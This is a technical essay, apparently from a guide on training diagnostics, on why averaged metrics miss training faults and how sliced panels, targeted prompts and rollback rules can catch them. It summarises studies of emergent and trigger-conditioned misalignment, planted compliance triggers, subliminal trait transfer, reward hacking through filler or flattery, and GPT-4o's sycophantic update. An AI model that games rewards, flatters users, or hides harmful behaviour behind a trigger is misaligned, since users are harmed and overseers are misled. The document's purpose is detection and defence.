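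Splitting the answers by setting can help much more than collecting more of them. If the overall rate was 0.1% and Nerdy's share was as OpenAI reports, about 2.7% of Nerdy answers mentioned goblins, compared with 0.03% of the rest. Roughly 600 answers from each group would be enough to show that difference for a word chosen in advance. A personality prompt is supposed to change a model's vocabulary, so the comparison would also flag many words that the designers wanted.

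The same problem affects the full screen. Fine-tuning changes how often a model uses many words, and with 51,000 answers, many of those changes will pass even a strict statistical test. The test guards against chance differences but doesn't separate intended changes from unintended ones. Most of the expected changes drop out if the comparison is with an earlier good run of the same recipe rather than with the starting model. Someone then has to read answers that contain the remaining words. OpenAI checked "frog" along with the other creatures, and most of its uses turned out to be legitimate.

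## Corruptions that leave the averages unchanged

An average can miss a fault that affects too few prompts to change it. It can also miss one that changes what the answers say but not their length, the refusal rate or the token entropy, as happened with the goblins in ChatGPT.

### One prompt in a thousand

Suppose a model refuses 95% of a panel of harmful requests. Training then teaches it to comply when a request contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or file format. The refusal rate on requests with the trigger drops to 5%, but only one request in 1,000 in the panel has it. The panel average therefore falls by $0.001\times(95-5)=0.09$ points, from 95% to 94.91%.

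With the same 1% error rate and 90% power as before, the sample-size formula for refusal rates gives

$$n=\frac{14.88\times(0.0475+0.0483)}{0.0009^2}\approx 1{,}760{,}000$$

prompts per checkpoint. A 5% error rate and 80% power would still require about 930,000. At the speed quoted earlier for a small model (five answers in 10 to 20 seconds), generating 1.76 million answers one batch of five at a time would take between 41 and 81 days. The requirement falls quickly as the trigger becomes more common. If one request in 100 contained it, about 19,000 prompts would be enough.

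Averaging detects this kind of fault poorly because the damage is concentrated on a few prompts. A team could instead collect ten answers to each of 5,000 prompts and raise an alarm if the model refuses any prompt three times or fewer. A prompt without the trigger that the model refuses 95% of the time has less than one chance in ten million of setting off the alarm, while a prompt with the trigger nearly always sets it off. The 5,000 prompts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one with the trigger, so this test detects the fault more reliably with 50,000 answers than averaging does with 1.76 million.

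In a real panel, the model may refuse some borderline requests only half the time, so each prompt needs its own baseline. The panel must also contain the trigger. If one request in 1,000 has it, a random panel of 500 has a 61% chance of missing it. In that case, sampling more responses to those prompts would never reveal the fault.

### Three flat lines and a wrong answer

Token entropy depends on the probabilities in the next-token distribution, but not on which tokens have them. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The correct answer is "No", and the model answers "No" with probability 0.9 and "Yes" with probability 0.1, so the entropy is 0.33 nats. If training swaps the two probabilities, the model is wrong nine times out of ten, but the entropy is still 0.33 nats, the answer is still one word long, and the model still isn't refusing.

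Entropy would rise briefly during the swap, reaching 0.69 nats when the two answers were equally likely. The rise would be easy to see in a one-word answer if a checkpoint were saved at the right moment, but in a 200-token answer with a single decisive word, the average per token would rise by less than 0.002 nats.

The reward can be just as insensitive to content. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a scorer as a lossy compression of what people want, so very different answers can earn the same score. In its example, a flawed scorer gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

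### Models that turn harmful but keep refusing

Emergent misalignment, the best-studied fault of content, occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained unflagged security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0% before training. The later GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to about 50%.

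The questions were ordinary, such as what to do when bored or what the model would do if it ruled the world. The corrupted model answered them, as a sound model would, but it gave harmful advice or praised Nazi ideology. There was therefore no reason to expect its refusal rate on harmless prompts to change.

Results on the harmful panel would probably have looked normal too. The models trained on insecure code typically kept refusing explicit harmful requests while giving bad answers elsewhere. The team compared them with "jailbroken" models, which were trained to comply with harmful requests. Those models did comply, but they didn't show the same broad misalignment. The Nature article describes this contrast but doesn't report refusal rates, answer length or token entropy.

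Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, did measure refusals. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their score is

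$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the model has used up. The table gives its average over behaviours and datasets, with the changes in refusals and in coherent answers.

| Model | Misalignment score | Refusals (points) | Coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.3 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −4.1 | −11.1 |
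| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −2.8 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +2.5 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | +3.8 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −1.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Refusal rates rose or fell by a few points, while misalignment rose in seven of the eight models. The bad answers in the training data caused the rise. Copies trained on good answers to nearly all the same questions had an average misalignment score of −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the corrupted models.

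The small changes in refusals don't prove that every model kept refusing dangerous requests. Ministral's rate of dangerous answers rose by 58 percentage points after training. If the refusal figure weights the eight behaviours equally, a 50-point drop in refusals on one of them would lower the average by only 6.3 points, which is the change reported. Some of the dangerous answers may also have replaced safe answers rather than refusals. Either way, a separate panel of dangerous requests would have shown a change that is hidden in the average.

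Coherence would have been the better warning sign here. It fell by more than ten points in six models, though measuring it requires a judge model. It would not have helped with Gemma-4-31B, whose rate of deceptive answers rose by about 12 points from 70% while refusals, coherence and general capability each changed by less than one point.

Even tests designed to find misalignment can miss it. On the eight questions that most studies use, models trained on insecure code or wrong mathematics had an average misalignment rate of 0.00. On fuller tests, the models trained on insecure code scored 0.18 for discrimination, and those trained on wrong mathematics scored 0.31 for deception. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, so the random seed could explain some of the smaller differences between models.

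### A misaligned model with shorter answers

Some emergent misalignment does come with a visible change in length. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice. By the end of training, 26% of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. Its answers had also become much more concise, and it had mostly stopped using lists and bullet points.

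They wanted to know how much of the total change in the model's output each of these shifts accounted for. At every second training step they sampled 500 answers to each question, then compared the distribution of answers from just before a given step, $P$, with the one from just after it, $Q$. Their measure of the difference can be written as

$$D(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x\frac{\left(P(x)-Q(x)\right)^2}{P(x)+Q(x)},$$

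which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

$D$ was computed first on the full text of the answers and then on labels from a judge model, such as "concise", "moderate" or "verbose". A label contains less information than the text, so its $D$ can't be larger. Dividing the label's total $D$ over the whole run by the text's total $D$ gives the share of the change that the label captures.

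Of the seven aspects measured, verbosity captured the largest share of the change, at 9%, and alignment captured 3%. The others were format, problem-solving style, completeness, confidence and variety of language. Together, the seven captured at most 27% of the change, so nearly three quarters of it fell outside them.

The 3% figure is a poor measure of harm because any change of wording counts towards the total. Suppose a model rewrites every answer completely, so that $D$ for the text is 1, and its share of misaligned answers rises from 0% to 26%. The $D$ for alignment is then only 0.15, even though about a quarter of the answers have become harmful.

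A chart of output length might have given early warning in this run. The change in alignment peaked around step 97, later than the changes in the six other aspects and in the text as a whole, which peaked at step 83. But the study measured verbosity with a judge's label, not a token count. It also sampled only the first 100 tokens of each answer, so a token count would have missed much of the drop in length. The study reports no refusal rates, and its confidence label describes the tone of an answer, not token entropy.

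A length alarm would also have been hard to interpret. The new style came from the training data, so fine-tuning on good medical advice written just as briefly should shorten answers by a similar amount. An engineer who expected shorter answers would probably have dismissed the alarm.

### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

The models above misbehaved on everyday questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced models that behave well on the same questions but misbehave when the prompt resembles part of the training data.

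In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, matched that of the original model. But it gave some misaligned answers when the questions mentioned the sea. The rate rose from 0% to 4.3% when a question about making quick money specified the maritime industry, and from 0% to 8.7% when a question about a road trip was changed to a fishing trip.

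The effect was much larger with insecure code. The team mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations, much as would happen if a bad batch got into a real training set. They then asked the model the standard questions with and without a system prompt telling it to format its answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with the coding prompt |
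|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every training mix with up to 90% insecure code. The good data had evidently taught the models when to behave well. With the prompt, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate by surprisingly little, less than 3 points, and some misalignment remained at only 5%. According to the Nature article, earlier work with standard questions had put the minimum share needed to cause misalignment at about 75%. A team relying on that figure could wrongly conclude that a small batch of bad data was harmless.

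More training on good data reduced the misalignment but didn't remove it. After 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the coding prompt was used. At that rate, a team would need to sample about 1,100 answers to have a 99% chance of seeing a misaligned one.

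Betley and colleagues had trained control models on insecure code that the user requested for teaching purposes, and these models had not seemed misaligned. But Dubiński and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing class materials. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

These experiments measured misaligned answers and, in two cases, accuracy on TruthfulQA. They didn't measure length, refusals or entropy, so we can only infer what those measurements would have shown. There was almost no bad behaviour on the standard questions for any of the three to detect.

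Good training data can also have this kind of local effect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four models on well-behaved examples about gender equality, privacy or safety. Misalignment rose mainly on test questions from the same field as the training data. In a small Llama model, privacy training raised the misalignment rate on privacy questions to 31.2%, while safety training raised it to 13%. According to the paper, general alignment tests may not detect a local fault like this.

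### Traits passed on through unrelated data

The cue in those experiments came from something a person could find in the training data, but in subliminal learning there may be nothing to find. One model generates data with no apparent connection to one of its traits, and a second model acquires that trait by training on the data. Domingues and colleagues list subliminal learning among the ways semantically unrelated data can cause misalignment, citing the 2025 study by Cloud, Le and colleagues that named the effect.

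An experiment by Betley and colleagues comes close to a corruption that leaves the averages unchanged. They told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue number sequences, and removed the instruction from the resulting data. Another copy of GPT-4o became misaligned after training on the sequences. Many of the numbers had bad associations, such as 666, so an attentive reader might have noticed them. Misalignment was strongest when the test question had the same format as the training examples, so the fault depended partly on a cue.

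Length, refusal rate and token entropy would reveal some inherited traits but not others. A habit of curt replies would shorten answers, and a reluctance to discuss medicine would raise false refusals. A political leaning or a fondness for one animal would probably change none of the three. Finding the cause in the data is also much harder than usual, because the examples are unrelated to the behaviour.

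### Instability after tool calls

Problems in the training process itself can also leave averages unchanged. Microsoft built separate percentiles into its toolkit because of instability after tool calls, during which average loss, KL divergence, reward and entropy stayed level.

The tool supplies text that the model would not have written, so the model has to continue from unfamiliar text. Training compares each token's probability with the probability under a reference model, which is often very low for the tokens the model chooses after the tool's text. The variance of the update grows with the average squared ratio of the new probability to the reference probability, and a few extreme ratios can dominate that average.

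Suppose the reference model gives a group of tokens a total probability of 0.1%, and training raises it to 5%. The ratio for that group is 50. If all the other tokens lose probability in proportion, the average squared ratio under the reference model is

$$0.001\times 50^2+0.999\times 0.951^2\approx 3.4,$$

compared with 1 before training. The rare tokens account for nearly three quarters of it. The plain average ratio, meanwhile, is still exactly 1, as it must always be.

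The problem showed up in the 95th percentile of the absolute log ratio, which stayed level or fell in ordinary text but rose steadily after tool calls. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the rise, which supports the explanation.

The evidence for this pattern is limited. Microsoft reproduced it only in a small experiment, which it says was not designed for statistical power. The text gives no numerical results and doesn't report output length or refusals. Even so, a mean over all tokens will always understate a problem confined to a small fraction of them.

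### The flattering GPT-4o of 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their ideas, including bad ones. The company began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why the company's checks did not prevent the release.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions.

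Part of the cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The user trial was a poor safeguard because a model that has learned to please users will do well in a test of whether users are pleased. The evaluation of GPT-2's summaries had the same weakness.

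OpenAI's account of the flattery gives no figures for length, refusals or entropy. Flattery might have lengthened answers a little, but a sentence praising a business plan needn't be longer than one criticising it, and neither sentence is a refusal. People also noticed GPT-2's reversed reward and the goblins before any metric showed a problem.

None of these accounts reports all three numbers.

| Case | Output length | Refusal rate | Token entropy |
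|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | not given | described, no rate | not given |
| Thirteen datasets (Domingues and colleagues) | not given | −6.3 to +3.8 points | not given |
| Medical advice (Arnold and Lörch) | judged verbosity fell | not given | not given |
| Misalignment with a cue (Dubiński and colleagues) | not given | not given | not given |
| Instability after tool calls (Microsoft) | not given | not given | level |
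| Flattery in GPT-4o (OpenAI) | not given | not given | not given |

The claim that these faults leave output length, refusal rate and token entropy unchanged rests partly on reasoning about what those metrics measure. In the only run with any measure of length, answers became shorter, so a team tracking length might catch more of these faults than the arguments above suggest.

### What slicing and targeted prompts can recover

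A team can report results for each kind of prompt separately, instead of averaging over all of them, and add prompts aimed at suspected faults.

A team that knows the condition needs far fewer prompts. In the example where one request in 1,000 contains the trigger, ten harmful requests that all contain it would be enough, instead of 1.76 million prompts. A healthy model should refuse nine or ten of them, and the corrupted one should refuse none or one. If the team raised an alarm at five refusals or fewer, it would be wrong less than once in 10,000 tries, whichever model it was testing.

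The insecure-code mixes show a similar gain. With the coding prompt, GPT-4o gives misaligned answers 25% of the time, so 16 independent answers have a 99% chance of including at least one. On the standard questions, the same chance would require about 1,150 answers even at the maximum rate of 0.4%, and a judge's occasional mistakes could easily produce as many false positives as there were real cases.

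The prompts also need a measure that responds to the fault. Adding the Python prompt but tracking only refusals would still give no direct measure of the problem, because the model answers these questions whether or not it is corrupted. Having a judge read the answers solves this. Another method is to write a good and a bad answer to each question in advance and track the probability the model gives to the bad one. Betley and colleagues did something similar every ten steps while training a Qwen coding model. From about step 40, the probability of the bad choices kept rising in runs on insecure code and levelled off or fell in runs on secure code. This method needs no judge, but it covers only the kinds of bad answer that someone thought to write down.

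When the condition is unknown, the training data is the best place to look for candidates. In the fish and code experiments, the condition was a topic or format from the bad examples. A team can list the topics, answer formats and system prompts in its data and combine them at random in the panel. With 20 topics, 10 formats and 10 system prompts, a panel of 2,000 prompts contains about 100 prompts for each topic, 200 for each format and 200 for each system prompt. If one format raises misaligned answers from 0% to 25%, the overall rate rises to only 2.5%, but about 50 of the 200 answers in that format will be misaligned.

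Testing 40 slices means each test needs a stricter threshold, but an effect of this size would easily meet it. A fault that requires one particular combination of topic, format and system prompt would be harder to detect, because there are 2,000 such combinations and the panel contains each of them once on average.

The list of candidates can also be wrong. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt during training to make bad examples seem excusable, so that the model won't adopt the behaviour in general. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary data, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In tests that kept the answer format of those examples, most of the trained models almost never identified as Hitler without a system prompt but nearly always did with the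 training instruction.

A careful team would have tested that instruction but might not have tested the opposite one, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which also brought out the persona at a substantial rate. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate was 0% in some training runs and 90% in others. A prompt that exposes the fault in one run can therefore fail to expose it when the same recipe is rerun with a different seed.

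In subliminal learning, the topic of the training data gives no hint of the trait, so even this starting point is missing. An attacker can also choose a trigger that no one would guess. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion two-word phrases, too many for any panel of test prompts. But a trigger planted through the fine-tuning data must appear in that data, and searching there for phrases that occur unusually often with one kind of answer is far more practical than testing every phrase on the model.

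## Reading the numbers together and acting on an alarm

Several faults can lengthen answers or lower entropy, so an alarm on one number is rarely enough to identify the cause. Looking at all the numbers together narrows the possible causes, but only to a limited extent, because researchers have seldom measured length, refusals and entropy in the same corrupted run.

### Which faults leave which signs

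The table shows how a run with each fault should differ from a healthy run at the same step. M marks a measured change, I marks an inference from how the fault works, and a question mark means the effect is unknown. Word variety is a raw count from answers that have not been cut to equal length.

| Fault | Length | Refusals, harmful panel | Refusals, harmless panel | Token entropy | Word variety |
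|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model favours length | up, M | ? | ? | ? | down, I |
| Loss divided by answer length | up, M | ? | ? | ? | down, I |
| End token masked | up, I | flat, I | flat, I | down, I | down, I |
| Entropy collapse | down, M (one run) | ? | ? | down, M | down, M |
| Entropy explosion | up, I | ? | ? | up, M | up, I |
| Template collapse | down, M | ? | ? | high, M | ? |
| Harmful examples in the data | ? | down, M | up, M | ? | ? |
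| Repetitive safety data | down, I | up, I | up, M | down, I | down, I |
| Reversed reward in an assistant | ? | down, I | up, I | up, then down, I | ? |
| Narrow bad advice or insecure code | down, M (one run) | mostly flat, M | flat, I | ? | ? |
| Reward for a favourite word | flat, I | flat, I | flat, I | flat, I | one word up, M |
| Random reward | ? | ? | ? | flat or down, I | ? |
| No fault, lower sampling temperature | may shift, I | may shift, I | may shift, I | down, I | down, I |

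Only 14 of the 65 cells are based on a measurement, and 24 are unknown. No row has both a measured refusal rate and a measured token entropy. People who train models on maths and search tasks log entropy, people who study safety count refusals, and few do both.

If the model refuses fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, that still points to harmful data or a reversed reward. High entropy with shortening answers suggests template collapse rather than an entropy explosion, which should lengthen answers if it changes their length at all. Testing whether the model can still match its reasoning to the right prompt would distinguish the two.

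Shorter answers with lower entropy are harder to interpret. They could come from entropy collapse or from a model that has started refusing everything, since stock refusals are short and predictable. The refusal rate on the harmless panel helps distinguish the two. Recomputing length and entropy without the refusals also helps, because both should return to normal if refusals caused the change.

The most ambiguous pattern is longer answers with lower entropy and an unchanged refusal rate. Three of the faults can produce it, but so can a healthy run in which the model learns to work through harder problems, and only accuracy distinguishes that run from the faulty ones.

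### A run with longer answers and lower entropy

Suppose a team is fine-tuning an assistant against a reward model and sees the following change on its panel over 200 steps. The figures are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, in tokens | 310 | 455 |
| Token entropy, in nats | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Refusals, both panels | flat | flat |
| Reward | | up |
| Held-out accuracy | flat | flat |

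Length has risen by 47% and entropy has fallen by 26%. An engineer might see two problems here, a model that rambles and a model that is losing its variety. But one change could explain both. The total entropy of an average answer was $310\times0.42=130.2$ nats before and $455\times0.31=141.1$ nats after, so the 145 extra tokens need to account for only

$$\frac{141.1-130.2}{145}\approx0.075\ \text{nats each}.$$

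A token has about that much entropy when the model gives one choice a probability between 98% and 99% and gives a single alternative the rest. Stock phrases, repeated summaries and polite closing paragraphs are about that predictable. If the model has only added such text, the entropy of the rest of its output hasn't changed.

The averages don't prove that this happened. Other splits fit them equally well.

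| Entropy of the 145 added tokens | Entropy of the other 310 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.42 | filler alone |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | some filler, some real narrowing |
| 0.31 | 0.31 | real narrowing throughout |

Filler is the first suspect because it needs only one cause, and because reward rose while accuracy didn't. If the filler comes at the end, average entropy over the first 200 tokens should still be near its old value. (The arithmetic assumes that the program averages over all tokens. If it averages within each answer first, the result is only approximate.)

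The quickest check is to read samples. WalkingLabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide*, an appendix to an online course, recommends reading high-reward answers, low-reward answers and a random selection. In this run, comparing the high- and low-reward answers matters most. If 40 of the 50 best-scored answers end with a paragraph restating the question, and only 10 of the 50 worst do, the reward probably favours that paragraph or something that comes with it.

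*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar comparison to date the start of reward hacking, when the model begins to collect reward through a shortcut. It adds a bias to a scorer, then tracks the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the share of high-scoring answers that use the shortcut. It counts hacking as started only when both measures cross their thresholds. Among the six kinds of hacking it reproduced, those based on tone or particular words tended to appear early and self-praise later. An ordinary team has no unbiased scorer, but it can have people or a different judge model score a sample and track the gap between those scores and the training scorer's.

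The next check is the matched-length comparison of Singhal and colleagues, which measures how much of the reward gain is explained by length. A more direct test is to delete the suspected filler from 50 answers and score them again. If the reward falls even though no useful content was removed, the reward model is rewarding filler. A small drop is only weak evidence, because the reward model may score the shortened answers lower for reading unnaturally.

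The team should also check what the code divides the loss by. Dividing by answer length can make wrong answers longer, but it doesn't raise the reward, so it wouldn't explain this run on its own. It is more likely to be part of the cause if most of the growth in length is in wrong answers.

If an automatic checker supplied the reward instead, rising reward with flat held-out accuracy might mean that the model is memorising the training problems or earning reward for its formatting. Verma lists a failure in which the format reward reaches 1.0 while accuracy stays at zero, because the model has learned how to format an answer but not how to find one.

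All of this depends on held-out accuracy really being flat. On a test of only 36 problems, the model could have improved by 10 points undetected, and if it did, the longer answers might be worth having.

### From alarm to decision

The first step is to rule out a change in the measurement, because repairing the model won't fix that. WalkingLabs advises checking the data and environment first, then the evaluation settings, then the reward, and finally the algorithm. The guide offers no measurements to support this order, but the early checks take minutes and the later ones can take days. Rerunning the starting checkpoint checks most of the evaluation settings. Verma adds that when badly formatted answers are common in evaluation but absent in training, it is a sign that the chat template differs between the two.

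The second step is to confirm the change on fresh samples. The reading that triggers an alarm is the most extreme of many, so chance has probably exaggerated it. Running the panel again with new random seeds removes that exaggeration. The second run also tests one number rather than 400, so an ordinary 1% threshold is strict enough. By the earlier calculations, this threshold requires about half as many prompts as the corrected one. Adding prompts from outside the panel shows whether the change extends beyond it.

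The third step is to read answers to the prompts whose answers changed most. A program can rank prompts by the change in log length, or by the change in refusals if refusals triggered the alarm. It should rank them on one set of samples and show the engineer another, because otherwise the top of the list will be full of prompts that got one unusually long answer by chance. If the top 20 are all medical questions, or all contain code, the team has a good idea of where to look in the training data.

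The team then decides whether to continue, pause or roll back. It can continue if the change disappears on fresh samples, or if the team predicted the change in writing before the run and the accuracy results support that prediction. If the change is real and unexplained, pausing is usually right. The team only has to save a checkpoint and leave some hardware idle, and a run that turns out to be healthy can resume where it stopped.

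Continuing a bad run can waste a lot of compute. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) flags a run if its entropy at step 150 is less than half its entropy at step 10. Stopping a flagged run at step 150 instead of step 400 saves 62.5% of the compute for reinforcement learning. But successful runs can also lose more than half of their entropy. The paper claims only that lower entropy before reinforcement learning predicts worse results, and says its cut-offs are specific to the Qwen models it tested. I would use such a rule to pause a run and inspect it, but not to abandon it.

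Verma makes a similar distinction in his design for an automatic monitor. If low entropy is the only sign, the monitor issues a warning and saves a checkpoint. It stops the run if low entropy coincides with almost no variation in reward and no improvement in held-out accuracy. He requires all three because some of his low-entropy runs were still improving. The monitor also stops the run for hard failures, such as invalid numbers in the loss or formatting errors that appear only in evaluation.

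The invented run above would trigger neither low-entropy rule. Its entropy of 0.31 is well above the floor of 0.10 that Verma suggests as a starting point, and the run has lost far less than half of its entropy. But his catalogue of failures covers it under length bias, where he describes answers getting longer while accuracy levels off.

Rolling back makes sense once the team knows what to change. Restarting the invented run from step 0 with the same reward model would probably produce the same filler. The team should return to a checkpoint from before the number started to drift, which can be well before the alarm. The CUSUM chart described earlier takes about ten checkpoints to detect a small shift, so the checkpoint just before its alarm is already affected. If the fault was present from the first step, none of the run's checkpoints is clean.

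### A rollback rule for search agents

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a rule that triggers a rollback only when two signals agree. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer research questions by searching the web and examining images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Entropy fell sharply late in training, and scores plateaued below what they believed the model could achieve.

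Let $\bar H_u$ be the average entropy over the $w$ updates ending at update $u$, and $\bar a_u$ the average outcome score over the same updates. The rule requires

$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u\ge\delta_H\qquad\text{and}\qquad|\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}|\le\delta_a$$

for $P$ checks in a row. Entropy must have fallen by at least $\delta_H$ while the score changed by no more than $\delta_a$. A fall in entropy with a rising score counts as ordinary learning.

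The outcome score comes from a judge model that rates each final answer from 0 to 1. The reward used for training also includes bonuses and penalties of 0.10 for behaviour such as repeating a search. The rule leaves out these adjustments because they can hide a plateau in the outcome score. For example, the full reward would rise if the model stopped repeating searches, even if it answered no more questions correctly.

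When the rule triggers, the program restores the model and the optimiser's internal state from the last checkpoint before the collapse. The optimiser keeps running averages of past updates, which would otherwise keep pushing the model in the old direction. Training then resumes with the entropy bonus raised to 0.005 and the learning rate cut from 0.000002 to 0.0000015. Tai and colleagues preferred this to a strong bonus from the start because the model already explores plenty early on, and a strong bonus then could stop it from using what it finds.

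They resumed from step 20. In the resumed branch, entropy eventually recovered, KL divergence grew more slowly, and the validation score ended higher than in the original. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison. The bonus and the learning rate changed together, and no third branch restarted with the old settings, so we can't tell how much either change contributed. The final validation score was also measured with up to 75 rounds of tool use. With a limit of 50, the model scored 35.7% on the same benchmark instead of 42.3%, so the comparison is fair only if the original branch was also allowed 75.

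A team using the rule has to choose $w$, $P$ and the two tolerances from its own runs. In short runs, the rule may trigger too late. With $w=5$ and $P=3$, it can't trigger before step 12, nearly halfway through a 25-step run. Each of the later steps in this run took about 25 minutes just to generate answers.

The rule also depends on the outcome score being sound. If the judge rewarded filler, the score would keep rising and the rule would never trigger. Replacing the score with held-out accuracy would make the rule trigger on the invented run above, provided the fall in entropy exceeded $\delta_H$. But the response, a larger entropy bonus, would be wrong because it would not stop the reward model from giving long answers higher scores.

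### The postmortem of a coding run

Verma recommends writing a postmortem for every failed run before starting the next. His template records what changed since the previous run, which number moved, what else confirmed the problem, when it appeared, the suspected and actual causes, and the result of the fix. It also records software versions, random seeds, and fingerprints of the chat template and evaluation script.

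Verma's worked example is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that he trained with GRPO to fix bugs in real software projects. In the first run, SW1, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps. Answers to the same prompt became identical, the spread of rewards went to zero and KL divergence spiked. Answers shrank to about four tokens. He blames the standard clipping limit.

His dashboard has panels for entropy, reward and its spread, KL divergence, gradient size and formatting errors, but none for output length. A four-token answer can't repair a software project, so a length alarm would have shown immediately that this was a serious failure. His entropy alarm might have gone off too late, because it requires about ten consecutive steps below 0.10. If entropy fell in a straight line, the alarm would have gone off around step 35, after the collapse was complete.

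Each repair exposed another problem.

| Run | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SW1 | ordinary GRPO | entropy collapsed |
| SW2 | Clip-Cov and a small KL penalty | entropy held, but the reward signal stayed sparse and noisy |
| SW3 | adjusted learning rate, stronger Clip-Cov and KL penalty | entropy held, but reward declined |
| SW4 | different loss averaging and partial credit | first stable reward signal, but the model overfitted a small set of tasks |
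| SW5 | about 280 tasks, constant learning rate | collapsed again around steps 18 to 22 |
| SW6 | learning rate that declines over the run, stronger Clip-Cov and KL penalty | stable to step 146, then no further gains |

Verma admits that SW2 changed several things at once and was not a controlled experiment. The same is true of most of the later runs, so the record shows which combinations of changes worked but not which individual change was responsible. He concludes that SW6 levelled off because the tasks were too hard for a model of that size. That is plausible, but the record has no run with a larger model to test it.

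The step numbers don't transfer well either. He writes in his catalogue that late collapse usually comes between steps 80 and 200, but his example run collapsed around step 20. A team that relied on that range and started monitoring at step 80 would have missed the collapse.

### When the warning number is under control

SW3 had stable entropy but declining reward. Clip-Cov was holding entropy up, so its stability didn't show that the model was learning. Any warning number can become less informative in this way once the training recipe acts on it.

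An entropy bonus can keep entropy high during template collapse, even as the reasoning stops depending on the question. When Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by how much the reward varied between answers, the push from the KL penalty and entropy bonus was equally strong in every group.

A length penalty can hide padding in the same way. Suppose an answer has 250 tokens of working and 60 of filler, and the reward model gives higher scores to answers with more filler. If a penalty holds the total at 310, the model can cut the working to 190 tokens and write 120 of filler. The length chart stays flat, but the answers are worse than they would be without the penalty.

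A team might add examples of properly declined requests until the refusal rate on the harmful panel recovers. I know of no experiment that tests whether this hides a fault, but a result on misaligned answers suggests it could. After Dubiński and colleagues used helpful conversations to repair a model, it still gave some misaligned answers under a coding prompt. New refusal examples might likewise restore refusals only for the kinds of request they cover.

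Controlling one number can also push the model towards a different shortcut. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* compares fixing individual symptoms, such as length or formatting, to whack-a-mole. A model that can no longer earn reward by padding its answers may flatter the user instead, which barely changes its KL divergence from the starting model.

It is more informative to log how large a correction the training needs. Some recipes adjust a length penalty automatically, for example with

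$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\left(0,\ \lambda_t+\kappa\,(L_t-L^*)\right),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the penalty per token at step $t$, $L_t$ is the average length, $L^*$ is the target and $\kappa$ sets how fast the penalty reacts. Length settles at the target when the penalty cancels whatever the model gains by writing more. If the reward model pays 0.02 per 100 extra tokens early in the run and 0.10 later, the penalty has to grow fivefold to hold the same length. The length chart shows nothing, while a chart of $\lambda$ shows the pressure building. It works like the gas bill in a house where the thermostat keeps the temperature steady although someone has left a window open.

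The same approach works for entropy if the bonus adjusts itself, as in the method of Jin and colleagues. The team can plot the bonus's size and how often it is active. For refusals, it can record how many corrective examples each new version needs to reach the same rate on the harmful panel. If one version needed 200 and the next needs 1,000, something in the training is weakening refusals more than before. The team should also keep some harmful requests that differ in topic and wording from the corrective examples, and measure refusals on those separately.

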